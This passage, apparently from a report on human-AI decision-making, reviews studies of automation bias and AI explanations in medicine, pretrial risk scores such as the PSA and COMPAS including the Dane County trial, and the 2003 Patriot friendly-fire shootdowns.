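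The average also counts every mistake equally. In 1,000 decisions, explanations would prevent the equivalent of 46 mistakes where the AI was right and cause 13 where it was wrong. Patients would be worse off if the 13 were, on average, more than three and a half times as harmful as the 46.

It is also unclear whether the students who gained had understood anything. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's choice every time would have averaged about 73%. Students who saw a single recommendation averaged 72.1% with an explanation and 68.1% without one. The explanations may have helped mainly by making students more willing to copy the AI's choices, which were better than their own.

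### Why explanations strengthened bad advice

A language model can write fluent reasons for whatever it recommends. Khanna and colleagues argue that people treat a good explanation as a sign of a good recommendation, but GPT-4o's explanations were no less fluent when its recommendations were wrong.

To estimate how far the students trusted the AI, they compared the changes in points with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the AI is right with probability μ and spreads its mistakes evenly over the four other drugs. When it recommends a drug, the odds of that drug being right should change as follows:

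$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{4\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the AI is right 73% of the time (μ = 0.73), its recommendation of a drug raises the odds that the drug is correct about elevenfold. A student who first gave the drug a 30% chance of being correct should therefore move to 82%, and one who moves to 95% is treating the AI as if it were right 92% of the time.

By this measure, students without explanations acted as if the AI were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88% and 79%. The students therefore overrated the AI even without explanations, and overrated it more with them. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

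Explanations increased the size of students' changes more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Khanna and colleagues took this as another sign of poor judgment, but this evidence is weaker because right advice often agreed with a student's first choice and left little to change, while wrong advice usually contradicted a student who had been right.

Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, as in the question about the heart patient. Many designers hope that showing uncertainty will make people more careful. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities put 18.2% of their points on the right drug, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. With explanations, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. Explanations therefore reduced the benefit of showing probabilities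 by nearly half, from 7.8 to 4.3 percentage points.

### Specialists who followed wrong advice

Medical students might be unusually easy to persuade. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. They assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

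| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from losing helpful suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product they use at work.

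Experience gave more protection against the AI's false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine doctors looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. The AI sometimes marked harmless variations in the shape of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

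In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the estimates, this time with an AI's prediction and pictures explaining it. In both sessions, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The estimate matters because one common kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. Below that, the test can miss a mutation and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

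With the AI's advice, the average error in the specialists' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when specialists followed the AI across the 25% threshold for testing, their decision changed from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 changes by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The share of wrong advice that the specialists followed would be higher, because the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right. Some of the changes might also have happened without the AI, since pathologists often disagree about these percentages and no group repeated the task unaided.

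The specialists also showed anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has seen. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the specialist's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. If a specialist had first said 20% and the AI predicted 40%, the two terms would add up to about 29%, which is on the other side of the threshold from 20%. Moving this far towards the AI is not necessarily a mistake, because it is reasonable to move halfway towards an independent and equally good adviser. But the specialists also moved towards the AI's poor predictions, though less far.

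Under the time pressure of a countdown, specialists gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.48, up from 0.41 without it. The advice overturned 19 right answers in both conditions, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

### Heatmaps that revealed the model's mistake

A heatmap might alert a clinician to a shortcut like those the chest X-ray networks used. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at the patients' X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

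Each participant first judged two patients without AI, then three with a normal model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half also saw heatmaps. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%.

| AI output shown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

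The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians still did not correct for the model's advice, even though the evidence that it was using a shortcut was on the screen. To use that evidence, a clinician had to recognise what the highlighted area showed, realise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then discount the model's output.

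Unlike GPT-4o's paragraphs for the medical students, the heatmaps did not clearly make wrong advice more harmful, possibly because a heatmap contains no argument for a diagnosis. Heatmaps also add little to good advice. In a study cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

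### Doctors who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT

The radiologists and pathologists in the earlier experiments were shown the advice automatically, but doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, could choose whether to consult it. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

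Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the errors. The errors lowered the average even though, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Like the mammogram study, this one compared flawed advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the same doctors would have done alone.

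Planted errors may also be more frequent, or of a different kind, than the mistakes doctors encounter at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial with real patients in which a chatbot called PreA prepared information for the consultation. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

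### When an explanation is easier to check than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking AI advice against the expected benefit, so over-reliance is not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. On this account, many experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

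Suppose, for example, that getting the right answer is worth ten units of effort to a doctor and the AI is right 80% of the time. A check that catches every mistake is then worth two units on average, because it corrects the 20% of answers that are wrong. If checking means solving the whole problem, which takes five units, the doctor will accept the advice. If an explanation reduces the effort to one unit, the doctor will check. But if the AI improves until it is right 99% of the time, a check is worth only a tenth of a unit, and even the easier check no longer seems worthwhile.

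Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with online workers, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In small 10-by-10 mazes, the highlighted line made no difference to over-reliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in 25-by-25 mazes either, although the researchers had expected one. In 50-by-50 mazes, where finding the way out was hard but following a line was fairly easy, the line reduced over-reliance. Later experiments made the explanation harder to use, for instance by replacing the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"). The easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced over-reliance.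 Paying people more for right answers also reduced it.

Nobody needed to know how the AI had found its route, so an explanation can be useful for checking an answer even if it does not describe how the model reached it. For the pharmacist's antibiotic, the model might write out a standard dosing formula with the patient's age, weight and blood results filled in. The pharmacist could then check the dose in a minute by redoing the arithmetic.

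GPT-4o's paragraphs about drugs were different because judging one requires the same knowledge as answering the exam question, even though reading it takes seconds. The markings in the aneurysm study led readers straight to the suspicious artery, but deciding whether it was an aneurysm still took experience. Very experienced readers could do this, and they were the ones the false markings did not mislead. A mistaken medical explanation also rarely contains an error as obvious as a line through a wall.

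### Deciding first and delaying the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on cognitive forcing functions, which push people to think for themselves, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. These measures reduced reliance on both wrong and right predictions. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so those versions would be hard to introduce in a busy hospital.

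Writing down an answer first offers little protection alone against bad AI advice. The medical students in Wuhan all did this, but those who had chosen the right drug still moved most of their points off it when the AI recommended a wrong one, with or without an explanation.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of holding back information. Online participants in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a face-recognition network that was right 92.5% of the time.

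In the first experiment, participants could choose whether to see the network's verdict, and they asked for it on 27% of the pairs. Not seeing it led them to make fewer mistakes when it would have been wrong but more when it would have been right, and their overall score did not change significantly.

In the second, participants always saw the verdict and could ask for the network's similarity score for the two faces. They asked for it on 13% of the pairs, apparently when they already doubted the verdict. They then followed the verdict less often, which lowered their accuracy when the verdict was right.

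In the third, participants decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer.

| Share of all decisions | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the network's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 1.9% |
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice. In the third experiment, rejections of correct verdicts rose as a share of the correct verdicts people saw, but fell as a share of all decisions. Participants rejected 41% of correct delayed verdicts, compared with about 6% when the verdict was always visible. But they saw delayed verdicts only for pairs on which they had already disagreed with the network, which is when people are most likely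 to reject its advice.

The clearer drawback was that nothing alerted people who independently made the same mistake as the network. Including these shared mistakes, 2.8% of decisions matched a wrong verdict, compared with 2.1% when participants saw the verdict from the start. Every participant did the task both ways, and their overall scores did not differ significantly. A hospital that used an AI as a second reader like this would catch some disagreements, but it should not treat agreement as confirmation when doctors and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult.

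### Explanations and warnings for selected cases

Since explanations help some people more than others, a system could show them selectively. In Wuhan, explanations raised scores by an average of 9.9 points among students whose first answers were relatively inaccurate but confident, and lowered them by 0.7 among those whose first answers were relatively accurate but hesitant. This comparison by Khanna and colleagues was exploratory, and the differences between the groups are uncertain.

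They calculate that, on decisions that come with an explanation, explaining the advice only to less competent doctors would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, and explaining it only when the AI is confident would raise it by 4.4. Under either policy, about half of all decisions would have no explanation and would gain nothing, so the average gain over all decisions would be between 2 and 2.5 points. On these figures, explaining everything is better, with a gain of 3.3 points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to when it was right. Its advice was correct 74.4% of the time when it was confident and 73.4% of the time overall.

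A separate warning signal may be more useful than the AI's own confidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light with a rating averaged across three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

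The trial does not show which of the two signals helped. Researchers had also written the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to share them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and give the advice a green light.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) adapted explanations to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. The AI gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In experiments with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. To do this in a hospital, a system would have to keep asking doctors how much they trusted it or infer this from their behaviour. Reasons against a recommendation could also persuade a doctor to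 reject it when it was correct.

### Comparing the team with the AI alone

Most of these experiments test whether advice or an explanation improves people's decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields to test whether people with AI do better than either would alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

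The experiments in Wuhan and Germany fit this result fairly well. Even with explanations, the students scored slightly below GPT-4o's 73.4%. In face matching, people who saw the network's answer only after a disagreement scored 93.2%, barely above the network's 92.5%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 did well on written cases by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

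This doesn't mean that hospitals should let the AI decide alone. Test questions give the AI all the relevant facts in writing, and a model that beats doctors on familiar cases may do much worse at a new hospital. The pooled average also combines two opposite results: adding a person tended to make the results worse on tasks where the AI was better than people, while the combination tended to beat both on tasks where people were better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The students in Wuhan were less accurate than their adviser, and they often gave up the right answer when they were right and the adviser was wrong.

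## Judges given risk scores for pretrial release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court official decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. Many courts provide a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence. The medical experiments mostly used test cases with known answers, but these scores affect real defendants, and one county provided them in randomly chosen cases. Courts use both readable and secret scores, which raises the question of whether judges make better use of the readable ones.

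### A score that anyone can add up

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points checklist. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the programme that supports the checklist, lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before then, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different combinations of these factors give two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

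Suppose the police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has an earlier conviction and another charge pending, and he missed one court date last year. His score for failing to appear uses four factors:

| Factor | This defendant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest (1 point) | Yes | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction (1 point) | Yes | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years (2 points for one, 4 for more) | One | 2 |
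| Missed court date more than two years ago (1 point) | No | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

A second table converts the total to the six-level scale, where 4 points gives a score of 4. If the man's lawyer explains that he missed the date because he was in hospital, the judge can see that this one event added 2 of his 4 points. Without it he would have 2 points and a score of 3.

Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must show the result for every factor on each report. Staff may not calculate official scores by hand, because people make arithmetic mistakes. Each area writes its own policy for turning the scores into release conditions, so a recommendation depends on both the scores and how much risk local officials will tolerate.

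### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

COMPAS, a risk assessment sold by Northpointe, draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its report shows the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars, each on a scale from one to ten. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret.

Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy after a Wisconsin judge used COMPAS to sentence him. The state said that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk measures. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

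Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score without knowing how COMPAS weighed its inputs. A defence expert said the sentencing judge did not know which population the program had compared Loomis with. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, such as his 12 earlier arrests. The court reasoned that he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other information made the score inaccurate.

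A defendant can check the inputs to COMPAS but not how it used them. The shoplifter could show that a missed court date had added 2 points, but Loomis, who could confirm his 12 arrests, could not find out whether they had raised his score by one level or five. Because the formula is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether it is simple enough for courts to replace with a readable model that is nearly as accurate.

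The court limited the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant checking as populations change. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be cautious but still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

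The court accepted that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence, partly because the sentencing judge had given other reasons. The judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but what people say they relied on matches their behaviour only loosely, and nobody could rerun the hearing without the score to check.

### The missing outcomes

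Researchers also have trouble telling whether a judge decided correctly, because they can see whether a released defendant returns to court but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The pneumonia researchers had the same problem because they had no records of patients treated at home.

Leaving out the detained defendants would be misleading. A judge who released only the ten safest people out of 100 would have an excellent record among those released, even if most of the other 90 would also have caused no trouble.

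A randomized trial offers a way around this when the aim is to compare judges who have a score with judges who do not. Suppose each group of judges handles 1,000 defendants, with these results:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Released, new arrest | 150 | 140 |
| Not released | 250 | 250 |

Nobody knows how many of the 250 in each group would have stayed out of trouble. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, the number who would stay out of trouble if released should be about the same in both. If that number is *N*, the judges without the score were needlessly strict with *N* − 600 people and the judges with it with *N* − 610, which is ten fewer whatever *N* is. The judges with the score also released ten fewer people who were then arrested, so they made 20 fewer mistakes in all, although the trial cannot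 show how many mistakes either group made.

### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide on pretrial release. They can release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected half of the hearings, and in those the commissioner and the lawyers received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them.

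Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts behind these percentages:

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
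| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners' decisions agreed with the recommendations about 70% of the time when they weren't shown them, and showing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Showing the recommendations must therefore have changed at least about one decision in 18, and possibly more if some commissioners moved away from them. Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. Commissioners who saw a recommendation for cash bail overrode it 48% of the time.

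The changes did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. A decision was a mistake if the commissioner gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again, or demanded cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of mistake between commissioners with the PSA and those without it. They also found no sign that commissioners with the PSA had become better at choosing which recommendations to override.

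### Comparing commissioners with the score alone

A commissioner decided every case in the trial, so the researchers could not use randomization to measure directly whether the PSA would have done better alone. They instead calculated the best and worst results it could have had.

In the hearings without the recommendation, judges gave 195 defendants a signature bond when the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and the records show how those defendants behaved. Judges required cash bail from another 89 when the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved with one is unknown. Suppose that 140 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Following the PSA would have meant demanding bail unnecessarily from those 140. It would have avoided at most 89 unnecessary demands, if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Following the PSA would therefore have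 led to at least 51 more unnecessary demands for bail than the judges' own decisions did.

The total number of mistakes is less certain. Following the PSA would also have corrected the 55 mistaken signature bonds. In this example, following it would have led to four fewer mistakes than the commissioners made if none of the 89 defendants with unknown outcomes would have been arrested again, and 174 more if all of them would have been.

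The trial's actual results had a similar pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the commissioners' decisions did, whether or not they saw the PSA's recommendation. For new arrests overall, the data did not show whether the PSA alone or the commissioners made more mistakes in total. The commissioners were clearly better only if one unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as one mistaken signature bond. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

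An opaque model did no better. The researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between a signature bond and cash bail. It was also harsher than the commissioners. Neither result shows that the underlying predictions were worse than a commissioner's. A county could make the PSA's recommendations more lenient by moving the cut-off for bail, without changing how the checklist assigns points.

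### Why the decisions changed but the outcomes did not

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) analyzed all of the trial's cases in its final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But across all defendants, 28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group faced a new criminal charge or arrest, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

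This comparison avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it counts what happened to everyone in each group, including those in jail. It therefore measures whether the PSA changed the results rather than whether each decision was correct.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement, both as best guesses. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failing to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a more lenient decision but not under a stricter one. If so, even a perfect score used perfectly could not have prevented much crime, and the lack of improvement is little evidence of how wisely the commissioners used the PSA.

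In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Outcomes can also change for other reasons after a court adopts a score. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA, but MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that most changes in release conditions came before anyone had completed the PSA report.

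### Recommendations that protect the judge

Some evidence on why judges follow recommendations comes from Kentucky, where judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), the state then began to add recommendations, but only for defendants with scores below a certain cut-off. Because judges had the same kind of score before and after the change, researchers could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

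Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that this happened because judges would take less blame if someone they released committed a crime, since they could point to the recommendation. The study measured only what judges decided, so it did not need the missing outcomes, but it also cannot show whether the extra leniency was wise.

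Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges in Kentucky changed how they set bail when they were required to consider risk scores, but gradually returned to their old habits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examined felony sentencing in Virginia. It found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, with no clear evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants despite their high scores.

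Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. A judge may therefore agree with the score about the risk and still override it. Young people reoffend more often, so this leniency looks like an error when judged only as a prediction. But counting it as under-reliance would assume that a sentence should depend only on the risk of reoffending.

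### Which judges gain by overriding

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared individual judges with an algorithm in bail decisions. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

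Studies of this kind fill in the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar defendants more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, of whom six miss court, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus 30 more, then 12 of those 30 missed court. The strict judge therefore prevented 12 missed court dates but also detained 18 people who would have appeared. Even the lenient judge detained ten people, so researchers have to extrapolate their outcomes or calculate limits on how many would have missed court. The method also fails if the two judges disagree about which defendants are risky and not just about how many to release.

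The result seems to conflict with the Dane County study, where following the score alone would have been harsher than the commissioners' decisions and no more accurate. But the two studies used different places and methods, and an algorithm's success in one city does not show that the PSA predicts well in Wisconsin. The Dane County results also pool the commissioners' decisions, so they could hide a few commissioners who overrode the PSA skilfully. In Angelova and colleagues' city, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges.

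### Does being able to read a score help?

None of these studies gave some judges a readable score and others a secret version of the same score. Comparing PSA courts with COMPAS courts would not isolate the effect of readability, because the scores differ in their inputs and accuracy, and the courts differ in their laws and defendants. The Dane County results do show that a readable score was not enough to make commissioners follow it closely or override it more accurately.

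One reason may be that the checklist shows how the points add up but not how well they predict. The judge in the shoplifting case can see that a missed court date added 2 points, and can discount them because the defendant was in hospital. But if people who score 5 miss court only slightly more often than people who score 3, correcting the score barely improves the decision. To override the score well, a judge has to know how well it predicts and how much the additional information improves the prediction, and the checklist doesn't show how much the additional information helps.

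An experiment on parole came closer to isolating the effect of an explanation, although its participants were not judges. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or deny parole to fictitious candidates. The researchers based the candidates on real defendants whose later offending was on record, so no outcomes were missing, and assigned each criminal history equally to Black and white men and women. Every participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was against an ethnic group.

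Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. A gap measured over fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Chance alone could therefore account for a decline of this size, although the researchers had run a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers of decisions harmless.

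The chart had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI. They agreed with 58.9% of its recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Accuracy stayed at about 60%. The recommendations were simulated and designed to be right exactly half the time, so following them more often could not have made anyone more accurate. The charts were also random, so they could not help people identify wrong recommendations. The experiment could therefore test whether an explanation changes how much people rely on an AI, but not whether a truthful explanation helps them judge when to rely on it.

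## Telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft

An air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire at an aircraft. Its mistakes are easier to establish than a judge's, because the wreckage shows what the aircraft was. Two accidents have become standard examples of opposite errors. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft after their system reported incoming missiles. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's computer held accurate data showing that it was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The Patriot crews are usually said to have trusted a machine too much and the *Vincennes* crew to have trusted one too little, though the inquiries support the first claim better than the second.

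### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. A computer in the control station classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that answers coded radio signals, but the Tornado's did not answer. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

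The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explains how the computer mislabelled the Tornado. The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The Tornado's descent met the criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably a kind of power failure that the cockpit instruments did not always show.

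The Patriot crew had little to check the label against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through another battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. Their system also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all the Coalition aircraft used. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

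The second shootdown, about ten days later, killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

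The people who fired on the Tornado believed a wrong label, but nobody decided to fire at the F-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The officer misjudged what the automation would do next, and a better explanation of why the computer had reported a missile might not have prevented that mistake.

### Why the labels were less reliable than they seemed

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with at least eight successes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few real missiles, they also make up 18% of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. Both figures leave out any misidentifications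 that did not end in a launch, and the Defense Science Board found that the IFF system had worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises.

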